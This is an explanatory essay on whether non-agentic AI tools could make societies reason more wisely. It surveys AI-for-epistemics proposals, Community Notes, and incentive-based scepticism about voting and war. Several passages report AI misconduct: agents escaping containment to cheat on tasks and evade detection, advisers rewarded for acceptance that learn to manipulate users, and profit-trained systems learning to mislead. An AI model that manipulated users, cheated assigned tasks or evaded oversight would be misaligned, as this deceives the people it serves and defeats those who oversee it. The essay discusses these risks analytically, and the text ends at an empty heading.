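# Whether non-agentic AI tools can make collective moral and strategic reasoning wiser

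## What bounded AI tools are and what wiser collective judgment would mean

A bounded AI tool is a system that answers a request or does a set task and then stops. It pursues no goals of its own and does nothing in the world unprompted. Examples include machine translation and programs that estimate the probability of an event or list objections to an argument. An AI agent, by contrast, plans and takes actions over many steps towards a goal. Some researchers fear that powerful agents could escape human control, and would rather the world relied on tools, at least until someone knows how to make agents safe. Part of the appeal is the hope that tools could help people think better in the meantime and so improve collective judgment. Collective judgment means the conclusions that a group, an institution or a society reaches and acts on, which can differ a good deal from what its members think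 in private.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky (2012) drew the distinction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, while explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal that depends on what the driver does next, so there is no reason to expect it to mislead.

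Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step procedures. Both first work out which action A would score highest on some measure P, given the data D. A tool then shows the user the calculation, including A's probable results and other actions that score well, while an agent carries out A. Most software keeps these steps separate, so programmers can usually choose the tool version, and Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of future AI. Gwern disputed this forecast in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expecting tools to lose out to more capable agents.

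The engineer K. Eric Drexler reached a similar view from software design. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, with translation as his model case. A translation system turns one text into another and then stops. To do this superbly, it might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but training it for quality and efficiency would focus that knowledge on translating. The task is therefore bounded, though the system's knowledge and intelligence need not be. Drexler argues that dangerous sub-goals, such as self-preservation and gathering resources, go with final goals of indefinite scope, and that a bounded task doesn't supply such a goal.

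Advice is a harder case than translation because its purpose is to affect what somebody does. Developers could optimise an AI adviser to predict the consequences of each option accurately, or for the results its clients get. Drexler points out that optimising for clients' results rewards manipulating them. Only an adviser optimised for accurate prediction is a tool in the sense that matters here, and even then, he concedes, competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

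In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree. It depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be very intelligent but have no affordances. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence without goal-directedness or affordances. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

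Bengio and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the proposal. First, someone could ask the system how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. If this loop runs long enough, the tool becomes an agent, even though the model itself has not changed. Second, predictions can change the world without any goal behind them, as when an election forecast shifts the vote. For the second problem, they suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or affects nothing.

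A bounded tool has no goals that outlast the request, takes only the actions it was asked to take, and does not run in a loop of acting, observing and acting again. It is also not trained with rewards for getting its advice accepted. It can still be highly intelligent and have very broad knowledge. A language model that lists the weaknesses of a draft law is a tool, but the same model becomes an agent if someone gives it an email account and tells it to get the law passed.

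The distinction has recently come to matter in practice. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. Bengio also runs LawZero, a Montreal organisation he set up in mid-2025 to build an alternative to such agents. Donors gave $40 million to start it, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

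### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that once humanity has reduced the risk of its own destruction to a low and lasting level, it should pause to decide what future it wants before committing to one. He called this the long reflection. The philosopher William MacAskill describes it as a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people can debate what makes a good life before they do anything irreversible, such as locking in one set of values or settling other star systems.

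Ord's case starts from his claim, made to the interviewer Andy Fitch, that humanity's power has grown exponentially over the past few centuries and its wisdom has not kept up. People normally learn by trial and error, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that ended humanity's prospects. MacAskill's reason is more about how values change. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that good moral arguments influence what people come to believe, but only as a weak force among many. The reflection is meant to give those arguments time to have an effect.

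No one knows how long the reflection would need to last. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* collects proposals ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objects that a central power strong enough to promote such a period and limit competition could itself freeze humanity's values, which the reflection is supposed to prevent. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far.

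A period in which the world built only tools would be much more modest than the reflection Ord proposes. It would presumably last years, since few governments would agree to centuries. It would also begin with nuclear weapons and rival states still in place, whereas Ord wants safety first and reflection afterwards. Both would postpone an irreversible choice, which here is the choice to build agents more capable than people. Hanson's worry also applies, because somebody would have to enforce the limit.

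*For A Deep Reflection* argues that once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, a few years of assisted reflection might achieve more than a thousand years of the unassisted kind. But the essay is about superintelligence, which leaves open whether bounded tools would give anything like that speed-up. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill suggested a division of labour that would suit tools, in which AI systems do moral philosophy and supply arguments while people keep the final judgment, at least at first. He thought it reckless to tell a powerful AI to find out what is right and then do it, so he accepted Karnofsky's step one but rejected the agent's step two.

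### Moral reasoning, strategic reasoning and wisdom

"Thinking better" covers both moral reasoning, which is about what to value, and strategic reasoning, which is about predicting what will happen and deciding what to do about it. The two require different kinds of help.

Population ethics, the study of how to value different possible populations, shows how much can depend on moral questions. *For A Deep Reflection* compares two theories. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level views add up only how far each person's welfare is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and a million people each have a welfare of 0.5, the population's value is plus 500,000 under totalism and minus 500,000 under the critical-level view. People who hold the two theories can agree on every fact about this population and still disagree about whether creating it would be very good or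 very bad, so better forecasting can't settle the question.

In other cases, people share values but hold wrong beliefs. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". In his view, hardly any powerful people want a takeover, but many powerful people underestimate the chance of one. He says his probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if he could count on people having well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. This is one hopeful researcher's guess, with no model behind it, but it gives an idea of how much he thinks is at stake in strategic reasoning alone.

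The two also differ in how they can be checked. Developers can score a forecasting tool against what later happens. Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, defines philosophy as roughly the attempt to find answers by thinking, without being able to observe them. Moral reasoning mostly fits that description, so developers cannot score a moral critic the same way. In practice the two activities overlap. Finnveden expects better forecasting to help moral deliberation, for instance by showing what would realistically happen if people lived by a given principle, or by revealing which moral disagreements have factual causes.

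Cotton-Barratt defines wisdom as thinking or planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. A plan lacks this kind of wisdom when each step is clever and follows sensibly from the last, but the planner loses track of the purpose and ends up working against it. Wisdom in this sense also includes noticing when the way people have framed a problem rests on a bad assumption.

Intelligence is the ability to solve a given problem, and knowledge is a stock of true beliefs. A war cabinet has both if it has accurate casualty estimates and can work out the most efficient route to victory, even if it never asks whether victory still serves the aim that started the war. Drexler's translation system is a purer example of having both without questioning the aim, since it could draw on nearly all knowledge without assessing whether anyone should translate the text.

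Taken literally, Cotton-Barratt's definition makes a society that never attempts anything look wise, so large errors must also include missing a great good and aiming at the wrong thing. On this reading, collective judgment becomes wiser when a society's conclusions contain fewer large errors, though errors that never happen are hard to count.

### From a good answer to a better outcome

For a tool to make a society's decisions wiser, five things have to go right in turn:

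1. The tool's output is good.
2. A person reasons better with it.
3. The group reaches a better conclusion.
4. Those in power act on that conclusion.
5. The outcome improves.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to cool its climate by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Officials ask an AI tool how likely the spraying is to disrupt the rains the country's farmers depend on. The best available evidence supports a figure of 30%, but the tool relies on a few optimistic simulations and returns 10%. This error enters at the first step of the process, and everyone who uses the estimate afterward can do their job well without correcting it.

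If the tool returns 30%, the official who reads it may still reason no better than before. An official who already favours the project might treat 30% as "probably fine" and skip the pages on what a failed harvest would do. Another might accept the figure without asking where it came from, and so be unable to defend it when a colleague objects.

A careful official may still sit on a committee where the most senior member speaks first and the others go along. The committee may also split over a moral question that the 30% does not address, such as whether it is fair to risk farmers' livelihoods to spare city dwellers the heat. In that case, the committee has a decent answer to the strategic question but has given no attention to the moral one.

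Suppose the committee works through all this and recommends waiting for a small trial, but the prime minister faces an election after a deadly summer and announces the full programme anyway.

The last link can fail even when the prime minister listens. Suppose the country waits, but a neighbour sprays instead and the rains still fail. Because luck also affects how decisions turn out, a single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of the judgment behind it.

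Weak links matter because they limit how much a better tool can help. If each of the five links holds four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the tool's output is good four times in five but each later link holds only half the time, the chain holds 5% of the time, and a flawless tool would raise that to just over 6%. Real links are not independent. For example, an official who knows that ministers ignore analysis has little reason to read it closely.

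### Effect size

Experiments on whether a tool helps people often report an effect size, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose people who assess a set of arguments with help from an AI critic average 75 points, and people who do so alone average 70. If the standard deviation is 10, then d = (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.5.

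If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means the average helped person does better than about 69% of the unhelped group. With a standard deviation of 20, the same five points would give a d of only 0.25, and the figure would drop to about 60%. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small effect on a decision about war can matter more than a large one on a classroom quiz. An effect on individual test scores is evidence only about the second link, since a committee of those same people might decide no better than before.

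### Four positions

Optimists think that many terrible collective decisions are mistakes almost nobody wanted, and that tools which help people understand the world and their own values could prevent a good number of them. Sceptics who blame incentives reply that leaders often know enough already and choose badly because choosing well would go against their own interests, so the chain breaks at the fourth link even when the analysis is good. Others doubt the first link. They argue that wise judgment cannot be split into separate tasks for tools to perform, because much of it lies in seeing which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. The remaining sceptics worry most about the second link, because people who rely on AI assistance may lose the skills they need to tell whether its output is any good.

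## The case that AI tools can make societies reason better

Optimists call their programme "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how people and institutions find out what is true and decide how confident to be. Lukas Finnveden, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar have written much of the case for it through Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps new organisations get started, funds some of the work to build the tools. These proponents hope the tools would help societies fail less often through ignorance and haste, but they don't promise an end to disagreement. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) accepts that a society with excellent tools might still split over values or meet a problem that is too hard to solve.

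### From cheap analysis to better decisions

Checking a claim carefully takes a lot of work, because someone has to find the sources, confirm that they support it, look for counterarguments and decide which witnesses to discount. FLF thinks that investigations fall short for lack of time and diligence more often than for lack of brilliance, and AI can supply diligence with little human effort. Finnveden observes in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) that societies already tend to converge where the evidence is overwhelming, so AI that produced such evidence on harder questions could bring agreement there too.

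People also need to know how good all this analysis is. Finnveden argues that researchers can test AI systems in a way they can't test human experts, who already know about recent events. Researchers can train a model only on material from before a certain date, ask it about later events and see which methods of reasoning get the right answers. Finnveden hopes that the successful methods will also help in philosophy, where there are no known answers to check against. That's a large extrapolation, since a method that predicts elections well may not help people work out what they owe to future generations.

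AI could also be used to check the records of public figures. At present, a pundit whose bold prediction fails can make another one, and few voters remember what a politician promised. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools that would show anyone's record on demand. It expects most of the benefit to come from speakers changing what they say because they know that lies will make them look bad.

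They describe two stable states that a society can settle into. Where most people are honest, a lie stands out, somebody finds it worth investigating, and the liar suffers. Where lying is normal, nobody bothers to punish it, so liars keep benefiting. Tools might move a society from the second state to the first by making exposure more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 10 by overstating the safety of its product and loses 50 if someone exposes it. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is only 5, so lying is profitable. If tools raise that chance to 30%, the expected loss becomes 15 and the company does better by being honest.

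The tools raise the chance of exposure, but the size of the penalty depends on how much people care about lying. If the penalty were only 9, the company would gain by lying even if exposure were certain. So a society that no longer minds lies could have superb lie detection and remain just as dishonest. Forethought replies that new technology unsettles old habits, so it is easier than usual to nudge a society towards honesty while people are still working out how to use AI.

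The last step is better decisions about AI itself. This step relies heavily on Finnveden's claim that most takeover risk comes from mistakes nobody wanted to make. Forethought adds that in an honest society it is harder to gain power by manipulating opinion and easier to notice which activities risk catastrophe. But advice from AI tools has to arrive in time, and Finnveden gives reasons to fear that it won't. In an earlier piece for Forethought, he compares "understanding" the world, through forecasting or policy analysis, with "building" new technology. Builders usually get faster feedback, can rely more on precise mathematics, and have less political bias to correct for. If AI therefore advances faster at building, people will have the dangerous technology before they have good advice about it, so he wants funders to support work on understanding now.

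### What the tools would do

Forethought's sketches of AI tools are specific enough to allow rough cost estimates. "Community notes for everything" would put a short card beside a questionable claim anywhere on the internet if a large consensus of readers would find the card helpful. Some AI systems would write the cards, and others would predict which ones readers would accept, so a card could appear before many people had rated it. Forethought guesses that handling a tweet-length post would take about 1,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for, and cost between one and ten cents. That is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader for a post with 10,000 readers.

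Rhetoric highlighting is more ambitious and much more expensive. The software would underline loaded language, selective quotation and citations that don't support the claim, with a one-line explanation of each. In an hour, a person reads about 30 pages, with 20 sentences on each. If the system makes five calls to a language model per sentence, at 1,000 tokens a call, the hour uses three million tokens. Forethought estimates that this would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Few people would pay that to read the news, but a legislator's staff might pay it to check a briefing. Writers could also run the software on their own drafts.

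A reliability tracker would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each kind separately. It would check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what happened, and promises against what the person did. Many statements are too vague to score directly, so the tracker would average the scores for their plausible readings. People could game it by saying only dull, safe things or by deleting old mistakes, so Forethought would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes things. One assessment might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

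Provenance tracing would let a reader click on a claim and follow it back through each citation to the original data. Software would break documents into single claims, link each to its sources, calculate how much trust each link deserves, and check for groups of authors who only cite one another. Errors would build up along the chain. If the software reads each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets a chain of ten links entirely right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

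Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes tools that would help people with their own decisions. A deep-briefing system would brief users as a chief of staff does, setting out the options, who has a stake in them and what remains uncertain. A reflection aid would patiently coach users with questions, helping them separate what they want from what they think they ought to want. A "guardian angel" would run in the background and warn people about to do something they may regret.

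Not all of Forethought's proposals are bounded tools. A briefing on request clearly is one, but a guardian angel watches its user all day and decides when to step in, so it's closer to an agent even if it only gives warnings. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect this drift to continue. Their 2026 paper, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describes a move from information tools to systems that pursue knowledge and shape public information without sustained human input. A world that allowed only bounded tools would have to give up some of these proposals or settle for versions that wait for the user to ask.

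### Who is paying for it

The programmes below mostly fund prototypes. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks from July to October 2025 and offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. The foundation asked fellows to produce plans and working prototypes, which they could present to funders at the end. It justified the programme by arguing that leaders facing fast AI progress may misread their situation or fail to coordinate, and that better tools could make races between rivals less intense.

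The Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, launched a $1 million grant programme. Its first 27 winners each received between $1,000 and $10,000 and had 90 days to build a prototype, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. Their projects included a program that finds gaps in an argument and suggests repairs, a bot meant to make heated online conversations more productive, and a tool for examining the assumptions behind a policy. The programme had backed more than 100 projects by the time it announced a second group, according to the institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. Ninety days is enough time to build a working prototype but leaves little time to test whether it helps people reason better.

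In June 2026, FLF opened a competition for methods of using AI to build trustworthy bodies of knowledge that other people can check and extend. It offered about $200,000 in prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 each, and entrants had until July 19 to try their methods on three test cases: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for people.

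The COVID case is also evidence against the idea that more analysis brings agreement. In 2024, two well-prepared debaters argued about the virus's origin for more than 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both expert judges decided that it had spread naturally from animals. Yet six people who worked through the same evidence with Bayesian methods, which multiply the starting odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, reached answers that spanned 23 orders of magnitude, even though each could show every step of the calculation. An AI that did these calculations faster would not have helped unless it also showed which assumptions caused the disagreement, which is roughly what FLF wants entrants to attempt.

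### Community Notes

One tool of this kind already operates on a large scale. On the social network X, volunteers propose notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. Unusually, the public sees a note only if it has support from people who normally disagree. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues discuss how they designed the system, which began as Birdwatch when X was still Twitter.

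At its core, the algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and iᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion. The algorithm derives this scale from who tends to agree with whom, without any data on their politics, and the result largely matches the split between left and right. The remaining term, iₙ, is the part of the note's appeal that viewpoint doesn't explain. X generally shows a note once iₙ reaches about 0.4.

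In a simplified case, the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and two camps sit at +1 and −1 on the scale. If everyone in the first camp rates a note helpful (1) and everyone in the second rates it unhelpful (0), then 0.5 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.5 + iₙ − fₙ = 0. This gives fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0, so the note stays hidden. It would stay hidden even if 90 of its 100 raters came from the first camp, though a simple vote would give it 90% approval. A second note that averages 1.0 from one camp and 0.9 from the other has an iₙ of 0.45, so X shows it.

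The rule makes it hard for one side to take over the system, but it measures agreement rather than truth. An accurate note will stay hidden if one side strongly dislikes it, and the system can still show a mistake that both sides believe.

Researchers disagree about how much the notes achieve. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) used other posts to estimate how each post with a note would have spread without one. Notes reduced views, reposts, likes and replies, and did so most when they appeared soon after the post. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes a muddled literature. Chuai and colleagues first estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Other researchers found that an account's followers and likes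 rose after one of its posts received a note. Notes could well slow the posts they're attached to and still make little difference overall if most notes arrive late or most misleading posts never get one.

AI could help with both problems, and X now lets AI systems propose notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers had a language model write and submit notes. About 13% of its notes reached helpful status, a higher rate than for 85% of all human writers and 78% of those who had written at least 30 notes. Raters judged only about 1% of its notes unhelpful. These figures may understate the notes' quality, because a timing disadvantage meant they collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises.

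AI writers seem to have had a substantial effect on Community Notes as a whole. They supported 86% growth in the number of helpful notes shown on X, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), and most of their successful notes were on posts where no human had proposed one. People still do well on fast-moving or delicate subjects. The paper compares its own AI writer with all the others combined, without controlling for running costs or the number of posts each one received, so the comparison doesn't show which design works best.

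AI can write any number of notes, but volunteers have to judge them, so ratings are now scarce. X therefore uses models to direct volunteers to the notes most likely to succeed. The developers also train their AI writer on community feedback, which rewards it for getting its notes accepted. Drexler warned against rewarding AI advisers in this way. The danger is smaller here than with ordinary likes, because winning over two hostile camps is harder than flattering one. It would grow if notes went live on an AI's prediction of what readers will accept, as in Forethought's version for the whole internet, because people would then read notes before any human had judged them.

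### Persuasion, early habits and trust

Proponents of the agenda have written some of the more useful criticism of it. They accept that the skills that make a good adviser also make a good manipulator. A guardian angel that can detect when its user is tired and impulsive could also use those moments to sell them something, and Forethought calls tools that manipulate or constrain people "fallen angels". In an April 2026 article for Forethought, Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt point out that a company could train its AI partly on profits without noticing that it was also teaching the system to mislead. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as a threat to the same collective ability to form accurate beliefs that the proponents want to strengthen.

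Finnveden judges a system by how much better it is at persuading people of true claims than of any claim, true or false. Developers can apply this test only where they know the truth. In philosophy, people are poor judges of whether a new distinction clarifies a problem or just feels satisfying, so a system trained on their approval may learn to offer distinctions that just feel satisfying. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt call the general problem "epistemic misalignment" in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*. Their example is a civilisation that hands its future to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, or mistreats ones that are, because its best tools for thinking about consciousness were subtly wrong. A system could mislead people in this way without wanting power or having any goals of its own, so limiting AI to bounded tools doesn't protect against this problem.

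Early mistakes might also be hard to undo. People stick with tools they trust, and wide use makes a tool look trustworthy, so a mediocre system that arrives first could keep its place. Finnveden warns in *Project ideas* that some people might ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find repugnant, and so never learn that one of those views was right. Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt expect such self-reinforcing loops to be stronger than in the past, because distorting what a society believes used to require many willing helpers, and AI can replace them.

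Finnveden takes this as a reason to start soon. Rivals may agree to give AI analysis some weight while nobody knows which side of a controversial question it will favour. Once it has favoured one side, the other has a strong reason to call it unreliable. But starting early can also entrench a mediocre tool. Forethought replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, so careful builders shouldn't leave the field to others. That only helps if the public can tell which builders are careful, so Forethought also wants systems that outsiders can inspect.

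The same article argues that weak AI models were the main obstacle around 2024, but that by April 2026 the problem was more that nobody had put in the work to build good products. It expects that as AI takes over research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. Forecasting should benefit most, because a forecaster can earn trust by being right in public. Fact-checking could suffer. It now takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, but cheap AI would let propagandists build equally polished fact-checkers.

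The good tools also have to be widely used, since they do most for society when they reach nearly everyone, and most people won't look for them. Forethought suggests building them into platforms people already use, as X did, or giving them to experts whose work reaches everyone else, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never see the data. The first approach depends on platform owners, who may lose money when a popular post gets a correction. Forethought also expects people with low reliability scores to attack the tracker and perhaps set up rivals. It proposes publishing the tracker's method so that anyone can check it, but few people will have the time or training. The rest will have to rely on a tool's track record or the word of someone they already trust.

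## The case that bad collective decisions come from incentives, not from poor information

Sceptics who blame incentives would expect many decisions to stay bad even if AI tools produced excellent analysis and people trusted it, because the people who make those decisions often gain nothing by getting the answer right. Voters and governments can all respond sensibly to their own incentives and still produce a result that nearly everyone regrets. This argument directly challenges Finnveden's claim that most of the danger from AI comes from unforced errors. The theory behind it is older than the field experiments on how readily officials use evidence, and it starts with voters.

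### Why voters stay ignorant

The economist Anthony Downs set out the basic argument in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about politics takes time, and it changes the result only if the learner's vote decides the election. Suppose a voter values the better candidate's victory at $10,000 and has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote. Study that was certain to correct a wrong vote would then be worth $10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or a tenth of a cent. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, that pays for less than a fifth of a second of reading. Economists call the choice not to study rational ignorance, because the voter's time is worth more to them than the expected benefit of studying.

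In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, the economist Bryan Caplan cites American survey figures from the 1990s that fit this account. 94% of respondents knew that a president's term lasts four years, but only 52% knew that each state has two senators, and 46% could name their member of Congress.

AI makes information much cheaper to produce, but someone still has to read it. Forethought's notes on social media posts might cost a thousandth of a cent per reader, but reading one for ten seconds uses more than five cents' worth of time for someone who values their time at $20 an hour. That is over fifty times what the knowledge is worth to them as a voter. By contrast, a law that takes a few cents from each citizen can be worth millions to one industry, which can then afford full-time lobbyists to defend it.

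The calculation changes if voters care about other people. Suppose the better candidate is worth $10,000 to each of 100 million citizens, and a voter values a stranger's dollar at one cent. That voter has $10 billion at stake, so a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election is worth $1,000, enough to justify 50 hours of reading. Many people may well vote for this reason, but the survey figures suggest that few of them study before they vote.

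Ignorance might also do less harm than it seems to. Suppose 90% of voters know nothing and choose between two candidates by tossing a coin. In a large electorate their votes split almost evenly, so the informed 10% decide the result. Caplan calls this argument "the miracle of aggregation", and it works only if the errors are random. If the uninformed favour the worse candidate by just 56 to 44, that candidate wins even if every informed voter chooses the other one.

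### Beliefs that cost nothing to hold

Caplan thinks voters do tend to err in the same direction. His main evidence is a 1996 survey in which 250 economists and 1,510 randomly chosen Americans answered the same questions. The two groups differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. For example, 89% of the economists attributed that year's jump in oil prices to supply and demand, compared with 26% of the public.

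To explain such gaps, Caplan (2001) proposed in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* that people choose how rational to be, much as they choose how much to learn. Some false beliefs are pleasant to hold. A surgeon might enjoy believing that drink doesn't affect his work, but acting on that belief would soon ruin him. If he votes for a foolish economic policy, however, his own vote has almost no effect on what happens to him.

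In Caplan's example, tariffs make every voter $1,000 worse off, but each voter gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing in them. The expected cost of the belief to a voter is $1,000 multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the election. The satisfaction outweighs that cost whenever the chance is below 1%, and at one in ten million the cost is a hundredth of a cent. Every voter therefore backs the tariffs and ends up $990 worse off.

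An AI tool that explained trade policy perfectly would not help these voters, because they don't want to hear the explanation. But the survey can't show that real voters are like this. Cato Unbound's *The Answer May Be Libertarianism* (2006) objects that Caplan's data show ignorance of economics, which better information might correct. Caplan also uses economists' views as the standard of truth. One of the public's supposed errors was worrying that technology causes unemployment, and AI has since made that worry much more credible.

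Another result partly supports both sides. The gap between economists and the most educated non-economists was 77% as large as the gap between economists and people of average education. If education caused the difference, much more education closed about a quarter of the gap.

### The gun-control experiment

False beliefs may also protect a person's place in a group. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but citizens can lose friends or even work for holding an opinion their group rejects. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested how this pressure affects reasoning. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an imaginary study. Some participants read that the study tested a skin cream, and others that it compared crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying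 concealed handguns. They also varied which conclusion the numbers supported.

Tables of policy data can be easy to misread. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so the table favours gun control. Many people instead notice that 223 is more than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

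When the table was about skin cream, people who were better with numbers did better, whatever their politics. But when it was about guns, skill helped mainly if the right answer suited the person's side. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if they would welcome it than if they would not, compared with 25 points for less numerate partisans. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, to defend what their group believes. If so, giving everyone an AI assistant might make political disputes worse, because each side could defend its beliefs more skilfully.

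This finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment on five political topics with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans. More numerate people did better whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the effect of politics appeared only among the less numerate half. Stagnaro and colleagues also list one earlier replication that succeeded, in Australia, six that failed and three with mixed results. One of the six, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans on questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

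A simpler bias did survive in the large replication, where people were still 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) found a similar bias. Participants guessed a politically charged figure, choosing a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the guess was too high or too low, and judged whether its source was truthful. A rational person would learn nothing about the source from either message, but the participants' judgments showed politically motivated reasoning on topics including immigration, crime and climate change.

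People would bring the same bias to AI tools, judging them partly by whether they liked the answers. But the replications also suggest that better reasoning makes people more accurate even on divisive topics, which is roughly what optimists about these tools need to be true. Kahan and colleagues also stress that very few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. For example, Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work.

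### How informed states end up at war

War is a harder case for the optimists because governments have strong reasons to study it closely. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), asks why rational states fight when both could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing in advance on the likely result. In his example, two states can divide $100 peacefully or fight for all of it. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and war costs each of them $20. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

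If each state is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon points out that the two governments could already improve their forecasts by comparing what they know. He argues that they don't because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and can get a better deal by lying about it.

In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have issued the same warning if it had been bluffing.

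Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not simply correct the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

Fearon's other explanation applies even when neither side has private information. A commitment problem arises when all sides would gain from an agreement but none can trust the others to keep it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states A and B divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. A war costs each side $20, and the winner takes all the money still to come. B has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but A is growing stronger, so B's chance will fall to 30% next year.

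If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × $200 − $20 = $120. If it waits, war next year will be worth only 0.3 × $100 − $20 = $10 to B, so A will offer it about $10. Even if A gives up the whole $100 this year, peace brings B only $110, so B attacks. Both would prefer a deal in which B gets $100 now and $30 next year, because B would get $130 and A would keep $70, compared with the $120 and $40 they can expect from war. But A can't commit now to paying B $30 next year, when B will have to settle for $10.

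Here the two sides agree about everything, including each other's motives. A better forecast of A's growth could even cause the war, by alerting B while it still has time to strike. Finland faced a related problem in 1939, when it refused to give Stalin some small islands partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that commitment problems deserve more attention because explanations based on information often account poorly for long wars. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to a state about to build superintelligent AI, since its rivals may prefer to attack before it succeeds.

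Fearon's theory assumes perfectly rational states, and he doesn't claim that real leaders always resemble them. Rational leaders who met an unexpectedly stubborn rival would sometimes conclude that it was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way during a crisis. He suggests that the difficulty of predicting how a war would go may therefore matter more than secrets about military strength. AI analysis could help leaders make those predictions.

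### Two games

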